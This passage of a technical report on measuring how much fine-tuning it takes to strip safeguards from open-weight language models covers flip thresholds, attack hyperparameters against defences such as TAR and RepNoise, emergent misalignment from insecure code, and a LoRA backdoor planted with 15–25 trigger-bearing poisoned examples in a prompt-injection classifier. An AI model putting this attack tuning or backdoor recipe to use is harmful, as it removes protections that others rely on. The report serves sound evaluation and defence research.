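A model's answers can be coherent and still change when the same question is repeated. Costa and Vicente asked models to play 100 characters and, as each one, to rate 30 moral statements from 0 to 5 ten times. For GPT-4o, the share of ratings that were 0 or 5 rose from 19% to 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code, and to 48% after fine-tuning on secure code. The ten ratings spanned at least four points for 109 of the 3,000 combinations of character and statement after insecure code, two after secure code and none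 in the original model. The model fine-tuned on insecure code answered correctly all 300 times when asked to look up a number in a small table, so it could still follow instructions.

Costa and Vicente also had the original versions of three models play eight cruel or authoritarian characters, who gave low ratings to care and fairness. The models trained on insecure code kept those ratings high and raised others as well, so their answers did not match any of the eight characters. Costa and Vicente conclude that misaligned fine-tuning weakens a model's ability to tell characters apart, possibly along with shifting it towards a darker character. Other villains might have matched better, and one benign control also lost much of its consistency, but the results still make me cautious about the word "switch". Before claiming that 50 examples moved a model from one character to another, an evaluator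 should ask each test question several times and show that the new answers are about as stable as the old ones.

### How the measuring prompt changes the verdict

The first public TAR checkpoint was supposed to have lost its knowledge of dangerous biology. It scored about 25%, the same as guessing, in the standard WMDP format, where the evaluator gives the model a bare question and takes whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest probability of coming next. Qi and colleagues wrapped the same questions in Llama 3's chat template (the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's), let the model answer in its own words, and had GPT-4o or a person pick out the chosen letter. Accuracy rose above 45% without any fine-tuning. If the flip threshold were 40%, this model would need some fine-tuning to flip in the standard format but none in the chat format.

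Part of the difference comes from a single marker that indicates the beginning of a text. With answers still read from the probabilities, Qi and colleagues tried every combination of the marker and the chat template:

| Model | Neither | Template only | Marker only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 71.1% | 56.5% | 73.2% | 50.2% |
| TAR, first checkpoint | 24.0% | 30.0% | 39.8% | 35.4% |
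| TAR, second checkpoint | 28.1% | 25.1% | 24.3% | 25.1% |

The chat template lowers the undefended model's measured accuracy, probably because a chat model tends to begin with a phrase rather than a letter. No single format is therefore fair to every model. The second checkpoint stayed near chance in every format, including free-text answers. TAR's developers had removed biology texts that were accidentally included in the data the model was meant to remember.

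The same marker affects the utility constraint. On BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, the second TAR checkpoint scored 24.9% without the marker and 0.2% with it, but its conversation score was 2.3 out of 10 without the marker and 5.3 with it. Qi and colleagues ran their broader utility tests both ways and reported the better result. For harmfulness, they reported the lower score, which also favours the model. An evaluator who wants a worst-case estimate should report the better utility score but the higher harmfulness score, since an attacker will use whichever format works best.

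Reasoning settings can have an even larger effect. One of Kaplan's models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason step by step before it answers. With reasoning on, models trained on up to three-quarters harmful advice behaved like the one trained on correct advice, and a shift appeared only at 90%. With reasoning off, the same models shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. A few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the change. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler seemed to hide roughly half as much, though Kaplan is less certain of that estimate.

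Operators often shorten or turn off reasoning to save money, so an evaluator should measure the flip with and without reasoning. The evaluator should report the two example counts separately, because their average would describe neither mode.

### From single runs to a flip threshold

Once each run has a yes-or-no outcome, the evaluator can estimate how many examples it takes to flip the behaviour. The threshold might be 20 examples or 2,000, so the counts to test should form a geometric grid, in which each count is a fixed multiple of the one before. Doubling from 20 reaches 2,560 in seven steps. The evaluator can use a coarse grid to find where runs begin to flip, then test that region with a finer one.

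For each example count, the evaluator trains several copies of the original model with different seeds. Each run uses a new sample of examples unless the question is about one particular data set. A few runs will show whether the transition is sharp, but a reliable estimate may need many more.

The evaluator also has to decide whether the number of training steps changes with the number of examples. If every run makes one pass through its data, a run on 400 examples takes eight times as many steps as a run on 50, so the comparison measures the combined effect of more data and more training. Giving every run the same number of steps isolates the value of having different examples, but the model then trains on each of the 50 examples eight times as often as on each of the 400. The two designs can give different thresholds, so a report should state which one it used.

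The share of runs that flip usually rises along an S-shaped curve, and a logistic model is a standard way to fit it. Let *p* be the share that flips at *n* examples. The model is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β × (log *n* − log *n*₅₀)

where *n*₅₀ is the count at which half the runs flip and β is the steepness of the rise. The left-hand side is called the logit of *p*. Solving for any other share *q* gives

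*n*(*q*) = *n*₅₀ × (*q* / (1 − *q*))^(1/β)

The model assumes that no run flips with very little data and that every run flips with enough. If benign controls sometimes cross the threshold, the curve needs a floor above zero. If some runs never flip, it needs a ceiling below one.

Training one long run and testing it at checkpoints takes less compute than training a separate run for each number of examples. If the model had not flipped at 100 examples but had at 200, the evaluator should record the flip as between 100 and 200, not at 200. A checkpoint at 100 examples in a run planned for 400 may also differ from the end of a run planned for 100, because the learning rate schedules may differ. A score can also cross the threshold and come back, so the evaluator should decide beforehand whether a flip means the first crossing or one that lasts for, say, two checkpoints in a row.

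Some runs will end without the behaviour flipping. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026), which tests a protection built into image generators, reports the number of passes through the attack data before a protection score falls to 0.225, the level of a model without the protection. If the score hasn't fallen that far after 20 passes, the paper prints "> 20". Fine-tuning evaluations can report such runs in the same way, as "not reached by 400 examples".

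Leaving these runs out makes a model look easier to flip than it is. Suppose four of seven runs first show a flip at 50, 100, 100 and 200 examples, and the other three have not flipped by 400. The median run is the fourth, which flipped by 200. Dropping the three runs that did not flip lowers the median to 100. Recording them as 400 leaves the median correct but makes the average too low. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, can handle both the intervals and the runs that did not flip.

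### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator trains 40 copies of a model, eight at each of five data-set sizes, and counts a run as a flip only if it meets both the score threshold and the utility constraint.

| Examples | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that flipped | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Half the runs flip at 100 examples, so the median threshold is 100. For the 90% threshold, the evaluator can draw a line on the logit scale. The logit of 4/8 is 0 and the logit of 7/8 is log 7, or about 1.95, so doubling the data from 100 to 200 raises the logit by 1.95. (The point at 50 lies on the same line, since the logit of 1/8 is −1.95.) The logit of 90% is log 9, or about 2.20, which is 2.20 / 1.95 = 1.13 doublings above 100. That gives

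100 × 2^1.13 ≈ 219 examples

The evaluator has to extend the line slightly past 200 examples because the logit of 8/8, the result at 400, is infinite. A maximum-likelihood fit can use all five points, including that one. It gives a slightly steeper curve with the same median and a 90% threshold of about 200, compared with 219 from the line, a small difference relative to the uncertainty. The fit's approximate 95% intervals are about 70 to 140 examples for the median and about 120 to 340 for the 90% threshold. Even 8 flips out of 8 are compatible with a true flip rate of only 63%.

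The smallest number of examples that flipped the model's behaviour in any run was 50. This minimum matters for security because one success is enough to refute a developer who claims that the model withstands 50 examples. But it is also the hardest figure to reproduce. If the true flip rate at 50 examples is one in eight, another set of eight runs would show no flip about a third of the time. More runs can lower this minimum but never raise it, so a reader needs to know how many the evaluator tried.

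The median is better for comparing two models under the same attack because it depends less on one lucky run. The 90% threshold suits an attacker who has to succeed the first time, perhaps a customer of a hosted service who expects the provider to close the account after one suspicious job. For this model the three figures are 50, 100 and about 219, so two evaluators could report budgets more than four times apart from the same runs.

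### A backdoor that appears between 10 and 25 examples

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained LoRA adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B to sort prompts into harmless ones and prompt injections, which are attempts to hijack a model with instructions hidden in its input. To create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, Lelle added a varying number of poisoned examples to 546 ordinary training examples. Each poisoned example was an injection that contained the trigger phrase and was labelled "benign". Attack success is the share of 60 test injections that the adapter classifies as benign when the trigger is present.

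A first sweep used one seed. Attack success was 0.017 with no poisoned examples, 0.000 with 3 and with 5, 0.017 with 10, and 1.000 with 25 and with 50. Lelle pointed out that a single seed can't show whether the change between 10 and 25 examples is sharp or is gradual with a lot of variation between runs, and trained 30 more adapters, three at each count from 15 to 24.

| Poisoned examples | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 |
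|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean attack success | 0.311 | 0.306 | 0.394 | 0.456 | 0.561 | 0.728 | 0.789 | 0.689 | 0.917 | 0.939 |
| Standard deviation | 0.086 | 0.068 | 0.079 | 0.139 | 0.055 | 0.171 | 0.155 | 0.217 | 0.024 | 0.064 |

The rise was gradual and uneven. Lelle identifies three thresholds: the backdoor is detectable from 15 poisoned examples, works about half the time from 19, and is reliable from 23. Interpolating on the logit scale puts the 50% and 90% points at about 18.4 and 22.9, which agrees with the last two thresholds. The first is less certain because the finer sweep started at 15 and nobody tested 11 to 14, so the backdoor became detectable somewhere above 10 and no later than 15. The dip at 22 is probably due to chance, since each mean averages three adapters.

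These figures are average success rates within runs, not the share of runs that flipped. At 19 poisoned examples, the standard deviation is small enough that no adapter's success rate can have been above about 0.64. The backdoor worked roughly half the time in all three adapters, so none had flipped if a flip requires 90% success. In the worked example above, half the runs flipped completely. Both cases give an average of about one half, so evaluators should publish the result of each run.

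Lelle attributes the variation around 20 examples mainly to which injections were chosen for poisoning. That may be right, but a single seed controlled the choice of examples, the adapter's starting values and the order of the data, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

The utility constraint held throughout, with average accuracy on ordinary test prompts staying between 94.5% and 96.8% across the finer sweep. This check was especially necessary because Lelle's scoring rule counts an unreadable answer to an injection as a successful attack, so a broken adapter that produced only nonsense would have scored 100%. The adapters still caught at least 90% of injections without the trigger, so they were not broken in general.

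Every run lasted 200 steps with an effective batch size of 16, for a total of 3,200 training examples including repeats, regardless of how many were poisoned. With 25 poisoned examples, the adapter was trained on each one between five and six times. The 25 therefore counts only the unique poisoned examples in a much larger run, and training once on 25 poisoned examples and nothing else would be a different attack.

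The grid of example counts has to suit the model being tested. On the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, five poisoned examples gave 58% success, and by 15 the backdoor worked almost every time. A sweep from 15 to 24 on that model would have missed the transition.

### Scoring the whole trajectory

A single threshold throws away most of what happens during a run. Dahlgren and Muhamed designed TamperTest to keep more of it. They observe that a model that stays safe for 400 steps is much more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end in the same state. At each step *t*, they define

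tamper resistance score(*t*) = safety(*t*) × capability(*t*)

Safety is one minus accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions, and capability is average accuracy on three general benchmarks (MMLU, TruthfulQA and ARC). The tamper resistance integral is the area under this score over a run of *T* steps:

TRI = ∫₀ᵀ safety(*t*) × capability(*t*) d*t*

They test the model every 100 steps from 0 to 500 and estimate the area from the six results. The values they report must be averages over the run, because a score of 0.3 held for 500 steps would give an area of 150. They multiply the safety and capability scores before integrating so that a model can't score high by being safe at one time and capable at another.

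| Model | Tamper resistance integral |
|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini-4K-Instruct | 0.358 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct with latent adversarial training | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.320 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct with representation rerouting | 0.297 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.284 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.277 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 0.212 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.194 |
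| Llama 3 8B Instruct with TAR | 0.145 |

Small gaps in this ranking mean little. Each benchmark has only 100 questions, and halving the batch size changed the result for Llama 3.1 8B by 0.022, which is more than the gap between the third and fifth models. Dahlgren and Muhamed say that latent adversarial training, which trains a model against disturbances to its internal activations, beat the undefended baseline, but the lead is only 0.005 and the comparison is between a defended Llama 3 and an undefended Llama 3.1.

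TAR's last place is more informative, although the paper gives its combined score as 0.161 in the text and 0.145 in the table. Its average safety was 0.917 and its average capability 0.144. Guessing would give a safety score of about 0.75. A score of 0.917 means that the TAR model got only about 8% of the questions right, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Ranking by safety alone would have placed this broken model very high, and multiplying safety by capability prevents that.

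The integral does not show when the behaviour changed. For example, a hypothetical model that scores 0.5 for the first 250 steps and 0.1 for the next 250 has the same average, 0.3, as one that scores 0.3 throughout, even though only the first collapses halfway through the attack. A developer who wants to know how much training the safeguard can withstand cannot tell from that average.

It also mixes a model's resistance with its capabilities before the attack. Eight of the eleven models have no added tamper defence, so most of them had no removed knowledge for the attack to restore. Their scores probably depend largely on how much hazardous biology they already knew and how well they did on general tests. The change from step 0 would better measure the attack's effect. Because lost capability always lowers the result, a model that became useless whenever someone tried to misuse it would rank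 badly, even though the attacker would have gained nothing.

The trajectories behind the integral are more useful than the integral. In TamperTest, safety and capability declined unevenly, and some models partly recovered before falling again. If a run crosses the threshold at step 200, recovers at step 300 and crosses again for good at step 400, a first-crossing rule gives 200 steps and a lasting-crossing rule gives 400. Publishing the safety and capability curves for each run lets readers apply either rule, or a different threshold, without repeating the attack.

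## How learning rate, schedule and optimizer change the budget

The number of examples needed to flip a model's behaviour depends on how far each example moves the weights, which the learning rate controls. Rosati and colleagues attacked the undefended Llama-2-7B-chat with harmful questions and answers at several learning rates. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, 1,000 examples raised its harmfulness score to 0.47 and 10,000 raised it to 0.74. At 6 × 10⁻⁵, 1,000 examples raised it to 0.73, so doubling the rate had about the same effect as using ten times the data. If a flip means a score of 0.6, it takes between 1,000 and 10,000 examples at the lower rate and fewer than 1,000 at the higher one.

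### Why only some learning rates work

For a small step, plain gradient descent lowers the loss by about

η × ‖g‖²

where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. Halving η halves the progress per step, so the attacker needs about twice as many steps. A rate that is too low therefore inflates the flip threshold, and the model looks more resistant than it is.

The estimate breaks down for large steps because the gradient changes along the way. Take a single weight w with the loss ½λw², where λ is the curvature. The gradient is λw, so one step multiplies w by

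1 − ηλ

With an illustrative curvature of 10, a learning rate of 0.01 moves the weight 10% closer to the minimum at each step, and a rate of 0.1 reaches the minimum in one step. At 0.21, each step multiplies the weight's displacement from the minimum by −1.1, so the weight overshoots and ends up 10% further away. A language model has billions of weights, and the curvature of its loss differs between directions. The directions with the highest curvature limit the learning rate, and even at that limit the model may learn slowly in flatter directions.

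The evaluator needs a learning rate high enough to change the behaviour noticeably but not so high that it wrecks the model. The suitable range varies from model to model. For example, the fine-tuning attacks in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) use a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for Llama-2-7B-Chat but 5 × 10⁻⁶ for Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, with the same optimizer and batch size.

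### The learning-rate window for RepNoise

A defence can move the window too. Rosati and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B-chat with and without RepNoise at eight learning rates and recorded these harmfulness scores:

| Learning rate | Undefended | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.72 | 0.00 (disfluent) |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.77 | 0.00 (disfluent) |
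| 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.00 (disfluent) | 0.00 (disfluent) |

For the undefended model, the learning-rate window starts between 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 4 × 10⁻⁵ and ends between 1 × 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁴. Results at the two lowest rates are no evidence that RepNoise works, because the same attacks hardly affected the model without it. The zeros at 4 × 10⁻⁵ and 7 × 10⁻⁵ are weak evidence, because the attacked model no longer wrote fluently.

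RepNoise did fail at a higher learning rate. In an appendix, Rosati and colleagues report that an attack with 10,000 examples at 3 × 10⁻⁴ raised the score to 0.74, about the level of an undefended model after an attack. Above 8 × 10⁻⁴, the attack made the model's text disfluent, although the table already marks the text as disfluent at 5 × 10⁻⁴. An evaluator who tried only 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ would miss the narrow range in which the attack works, and might report that no learning rate defeats the defence.

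Longer training lowered the minimum learning rate at which attacks succeeded. With two epochs over the same 10,000 examples, they succeeded at 8 × 10⁻⁵ and above. The attacker could therefore train on 10,000 examples at the higher learning rate or 20,000, counting repeats, at the lower one. All these figures come from one random seed, and they differed with other seeds.

They also apply to only one kind of data. Rosati and colleagues trained the RepNoise model on 100 questions from HEx-PHI, a collection of harmful requests, for 25 epochs, or 2,500 examples seen. The score reached 0.74, even though the learning rate started at only 2 × 10⁻⁵. With the same settings and 100 examples from BeaverTails, the collection used to train the defence, the score was 0.06. A claim that RepNoise resists attacks at learning rates below 3 × 10⁻⁴ would be wrong for an attacker with other data.

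Changing the learning rate can reverse a ranking of defences. Security Vectors is a defence for providers who control the fine-tuning. During the customer's run, the provider attaches a frozen LoRA adapter that already predicts harmful text well, so the model has little left to learn from such text. After 10,000 examples at 3 × 10⁻⁵, Security Vectors scored 0.08 and RepNoise scored 0.12. At 8 × 10⁻⁵, Security Vectors scored 0.66 and RepNoise still scored 0.12. In a separate test on toxic text, a simpler defence, which raised the loss on harmful text while preserving ordinary ability, went from 0.00 (perfect resistance) at 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.77 at 6 × 10⁻⁵.

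More data does not always have the same effect as a higher learning rate. Rosati and colleagues also built a version of RepNoise that left the model's last layer unchanged. It withstood 1,000 examples at a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵, scoring 0.09, but failed after 10,000 examples at half that rate (3 × 10⁻⁵), scoring 0.67. Evaluators should therefore vary both the number of examples and the learning rate, and should not multiply them into a single measure of attack strength.

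### Learning rate in ordinary fine-tuning

The careless user from the start of this report also chooses a learning rate, usually with only the task in mind. A 2023 study by Qi and others drew attention to such users by showing that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. Rosati and colleagues repeated one of the study's experiments, training Llama-2-7B-chat on the 52,002 ordinary instructions in the Alpaca data set. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the model's answers on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average rose from 1.02 before training to 1.68 after.

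In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025), harmfulness after fine-tuning rose with the learning rate and levelled off above 5 × 10⁻⁵. The training data were harmless but unusual samples, which a filter had picked from Dolly, a public set of instructions and answers. The paper suggests a lower learning rate as a simple mitigation.

That suggestion helps only where a provider runs the training and can cap the learning rate. Even then, the provider probably also needs to cap the amount of training, since a customer can make up for smaller steps by taking more of them. The two-epoch attacks on RepNoise worked in roughly this way. The Dolly samples were chosen for their effect on safety, so the same learning rates may do less harm with a typical customer's data.

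### TAR and the unstable start

An attack may fail because the training itself went wrong. Qi and colleagues plotted the training loss for two attacks that often failed against TAR. In both, the loss rose sharply during the first few steps, when the gradients were extremely large. They suspected that these gradients caused large, unintended changes to the weights and damaged the model before it could learn anything.

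To test the idea, they repeated one earlier attack but lengthened its warm-up from 30 steps to 100 and added a cosine decay. They kept the same data, peak learning rate (2 × 10⁻⁵), batch size (64) and number of steps (1,000). The loss fell smoothly towards zero, and the attack recovered most of the model's accuracy on hazardous biology every time. They estimated that each of the two attacks took 8.8 × 10¹⁷ operations.

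The successful attack was gentler over the whole run as well as at the start. The learning rate summed over all steps is a rough measure of how strongly an attack updates the weights. This sum is about 985η for the earlier attack and about 500η, or roughly half as much, for the successful one (50η from the warm-up and 450η from the decay, if the decay ends at zero). Because Qi and colleagues changed the warm-up and the decay together, their result doesn't show how much each contributed.

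Tamirisa and colleagues, by contrast, take a TAR loss curve as clear evidence that the method works as intended. In one of their attacks, the loss stayed above 7 for all 1,000 steps, while the same attack broke a model protected by another unlearning method in fewer than 20. For about the first 200 steps, the TAR model spread its predictions almost evenly over the whole vocabulary, which is what TAR trains it to do.

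Both interpretations can be right. The six simulated attacks in TAR's biosecurity training all used AdamW at 2 × 10⁻⁵ or 4 × 10⁻⁵ with no warm-up. This training favours any change to the weights that makes those six attacks fail, which could include moving them to a point where an abrupt first step ruins the model. TAR would then meet its training objective but give little protection against an attacker who warms up the learning rate.

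Two other findings by Tamirisa and colleagues fit this explanation. When an attacked TAR model still scored low on hazardous biology, it also scored low on general subjects, as would be expected if the attack had damaged the whole model. TAR's protection was also uneven at learning rates it had not been trained against. The only such rate in their list of biosecurity attacks is 2 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the lower training rate. TAR may therefore be weaker when the attacker lowers the learning rate, unlike RepNoise, which failed when the attacker raised it.

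Later tests have not settled how much of TAR's protection survives a learning-rate warm-up. Of the 26 biosecurity attacks in the revised evaluation by Tamirisa and colleagues, three used a warm-up, each of 30 steps rather than the 100 that worked for Qi and colleagues. The TamperBench searches by Hossain and colleagues covered constant and cosine schedules but no warm-up. In those searches, TAR lowered the worst-case StrongREJECT score by 0.12, but some of that reduction may come from the same instability. The toolkit supports warm-up, so another evaluator could test this.

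### Warm-up in short runs

Adding a long warm-up to every attack would create a different error. Suppose an evaluator uses a 100-step warm-up and batches of 8. A run on 200 examples lasts 25 steps, so its learning rate never exceeds a quarter of the stated value. A run on 1,600 examples reaches the full rate halfway through. The smaller data set would look less effective partly because the model trained on it at a lower rate.

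Setting the warm-up as a share of the run avoids that problem, but longer runs then warm up more slowly. Rosati and colleagues used 10%, which at their stated batch size of 8 is about 12 steps for 1,000 examples and 125 for 10,000. Against a defence like TAR, the larger run might succeed because of its slower warm-up rather than the extra data. An evaluator who finds a flip threshold with one kind of warm-up should repeat the runs near the threshold with the other.

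Warm-up can also help a defender who controls the training. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* tests a loss that limits how far the model's predictions move from the original model's. The two models are identical at the first step, so the limit has no effect yet, and a few full-size steps might break the safeguard. A 10-step warm-up keeps those steps small until the limit takes effect.

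### Comparing optimizers

The same learning rate can mean very different things under two optimizers. Plain stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, changes each weight by η times its gradient. AdamW changes it by about

η × m / √v

where m and v are the running averages of recent gradients and of their squares. (The full rule also includes weight decay and a small constant that prevents division by zero.) At the first step, m/√v is 1 or −1 for every weight, so each weight moves by about η however large or small its gradient is.

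If a gradient of length 1 is spread evenly over 8 billion weights, its component for each weight is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the first SGD step moves each weight by about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the first AdamW step moves it by 2 × 10⁻⁵, about 90,000 times as far. An evaluator who switches from AdamW to SGD without raising the learning rate has probably run an attack that barely changes the model.

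Four of the 26 biosecurity attacks on TAR may have used learning rates too low for their optimizers. Two used SGD with momentum and two used Adadelta, whose usual learning rate is 1, and all four ran at 2 × 10⁻⁵ or 4 × 10⁻⁵. The effect on the headline result is small. Accuracy on hazardous biology was 28.1% before the attacks and averaged 35.2% after them. If the four attacks changed nothing, leaving them out would raise the average to about 36.5%. But these four attacks add little support to the claim that TAR withstands a variety of optimizers.

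AdamW also complicates the explanation of TAR's loss spike. Because it rescales every update, an enormous gradient does not make the first step larger. But such a gradient means the loss is very steep at that point, so even a step of normal size can do great damage. Large early gradients also stay in v for a long time. As an illustration, suppose v's decay rate has the common setting of 0.999, the first gradient is 100 times the normal size, and all later gradients are normal. Updates would then be about a tenth of their normal size at step 100 and a quarter at step 500. This could help explain why the loss stayed high for so long, though Qi and colleagues did not test it.

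Hossain and colleagues compared optimizers using LoRA attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 70 trials for each variant. With 64 harmful examples and AdamW, the best trials scored about 0.63 on StrongREJECT. Allowing the search to choose SGD or AdaFactor, an optimizer designed to save memory, produced no stronger attack, and the best trials still used AdamW. Raising the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 increased the best score to about 0.7, but may also have reduced the model's general ability.

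This supports AdamW as a default, and Hossain and colleagues claim no more than that. It does not show that AdamW is the strongest choice against every defence, since they tested one model without an added defence, and SGD can compete only if the search includes learning rates that suit it. Using 47 times as many examples improved the score by only about 0.07, with one search for each dataset size. Still, an evaluator with spare compute would do better to try more data than more optimizers.

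Adding data can also weaken an attack. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, harmfulness peaked at around 50 to 100 filtered Dolly samples and then declined, probably because a larger selection includes samples less connected to harmful behaviour. A flip curve that always rises with the number of examples would not fit this kind of attack.

The optimizer's name and learning rate do not fully define an attack. Qi and colleagues repeated the RepNoise attacks at the same nominal rates with a standard Hugging Face trainer, and the defence failed more consistently than with the original code. One difference was that the original code computed the loss on every token, including the prompt and the padding (filler that brings examples to equal length), while the new code used only the response. AdamW's settings also vary. The average m gives past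 gradients a weight of 0.5 at each step in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, but 0.9 in the HEx-PHI attack by Rosati and colleagues.

### Signs that a run was undertrained or broken

A low harmfulness score after an attack can mean that the safeguard held, the attack was too weak, or the training broke the model. Training records usually help to distinguish a weak attack from a broken model.

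| What to check | Undertrained | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Hardly changes, or is still falling at the end | Jumps, then stays high or swings widely |
| Gradient size | Steady | Very large in the first steps or in bursts |
| Answers | Coherent and close to the original model's | Repetitive, garbled or empty |
| General ability | Close to the original | Far below it |
| Effect of a higher rate | Stronger attack | More damage |
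| Effect of a lower rate | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |

The loss is easier to judge by comparison with log V, the loss of a model that guesses evenly among all V tokens in its vocabulary. For Llama 3, which has 128,256 tokens, log V is 11.76. A loss of 7, the lowest that the attack by Tamirisa and colleagues reached against TAR, corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 1,100 for the correct next token. A model with that loss cannot write useful text about biology or, probably, much else. Many trainers clip gradients, scaling down any above a set size, so the evaluator should record gradient size before clipping.

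An evaluator can catch an undertrained attack by running it on the same model without the defence. Rosati and colleagues did this with an attack from the 2023 study by Qi and others, using 100 harmful examples of their own because the original ones were not public. The undefended model's score rose only from 0.04 to 0.06, so they built stronger attacks. If they had run the weak attack only on the model defended with RepNoise, they could have mistaken the attack's failure for the model's resistance.

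Weak attacks can make a poor defence look effective. Hossain and colleagues tested Booster, a defence designed to limit the effect of a single harmful training step. They first tuned its settings against an attack with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. The defended Qwen3-8B scored 0.07 on StrongREJECT after an attack of that strength, but at least 0.82 after a full-strength attack.

The evaluator has to tune the learning rate and warm-up on the defended model itself, even if the attack succeeds on an undefended one, because the defence may have changed which learning rates work. If the best rate in the search is the highest or lowest one tried, the search should continue in that direction. A run whose loss explodes should not count as resistance until the evaluator has also tried a lower rate, a longer warm-up and gradient clipping.

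## How adapter rank and batch size change the budget

A learning rate that suits full fine-tuning is usually too low for LoRA. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study of ordinary fine-tuning by the AI company Thinking Machines, the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning across 14 Llama and Qwen models. An evaluator who runs both at the same rate is therefore probably comparing a well-tuned attack with a badly tuned one. Changing the adapter rank or batch size causes a similar problem, because either can change how far a given learning rate moves the model.

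### What rank limits

LoRA adds (α/r)BA to a weight matrix, where r is the adapter's rank. The product BA is a sum of r pieces, each made from one column of B and one row of A, so the adapter can change a layer's output in at most r independent directions. Rank also sets the number of trainable values. For Llama-3.1-8B, an adapter on every layer has about 3 million values at rank 1 and about 700 million at rank 256.

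Most attacks on propensities contain too little information to fill even a small adapter. Thinking Machines cite an estimate that a neural network can store 2 bits per parameter, and they say a model has to memorise at most about 1 bit per token of typical training text. By those figures, the invented attack with 1,350 examples of 500 tokens contains at most 675,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter could hold about 6 million. The long biology attacks by O'Brien and colleagues used about 152 million unique tokens, and storing them all would take a rank of roughly 25. When an adapter runs out of capacity, learning slows but doesn't stop.

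LoRA multiplies the adapter's update by α/r, so it is hard to change the rank r without also changing α or this multiplier. Thinking Machines kept α at 32 for every rank. At the first training step, each of the adapter's r rank-one components has the same expected update, and dividing by r averages them, so the expected change to the model doesn't depend on rank. Early in training, the learning curves were so similar across ranks that the researchers suspected a bug. The best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512.

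Other teams raise α along with the rank. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) sets α equal to r, so the scaling factor α/r is always 1. The adapter's rank-one components are then summed instead of averaged, and low ranks need higher learning rates than high ranks. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) gives a mathematical framework for predicting how the best learning rate changes with rank. A reader who is told only that ranks 8 and 64 were compared at the same learning rate can't tell whether the larger adapter also took larger steps.

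### Two set-ups for emergent misalignment

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They also ran the sequence in the opposite order. They used two LoRA set-ups:

| | Rank-1 set-up | Rank-32 set-up |
|---|---|---|
| α | 256 | 64 |
| Scaling factor α/r | 256 | 2 |
| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
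| α × learning rate | 0.00512 | 0.00064 |
| Where the adapter applies | A single adapter | All target modules |

The scaling factors differ by a factor of 128, so any difference in results could come from scaling instead of rank. That ratio overstates the difference in update size, because the rank-32 adapter adds up 32 pieces before scaling them. With AdamW and the same starting values for A, the expected first update to a matrix is proportional to α times the learning rate. This update is about eight times as large in the rank-1 set-up, but the rank-32 set-up changes many more matrices.

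A cleaner test would keep α at 256, adapt the same matrices, and raise the rank to 32, which gives a scaling factor of 8. The evaluator would then tune the learning rate separately at each rank. Using equal scaling factors and a shared learning rate would not be a fair comparison, because the higher rank would take larger steps.

Rao and colleagues tested whether the same pattern appeared in both set-ups, and at first it did. The model became misaligned quickly and returned to normal after about 40 safe examples. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared once the team matched their lengths. The difference in length affected the result more visibly than anything the team could have attributed to rank.

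### LoRA and full fine-tuning against TAR

Tests of the TAR defence give the cleanest comparison between LoRA and training all the weights in attacks on a safeguard. Qi and colleagues re-ran two attacks that used the same biology text, a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, batches of 64 and 1,000 steps. One trained all the weights, and Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that it only partly restored the model's accuracy on hazardous biology, to about 45%. The other attack used LoRA and largely broke the safeguard in both the original tests and the re-tests.

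LoRA and full fine-tuning attacks differ partly in how reliably they succeed. When Qi and colleagues repeated the full fine-tuning attack with five seeds, the best run exceeded 60%. Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested TAR with both kinds of fine-tuning and found that the same attack could succeed from some initializations and fail from others. Comparing one LoRA run with one full fine-tuning run would therefore give only weak evidence of how the two methods differ.

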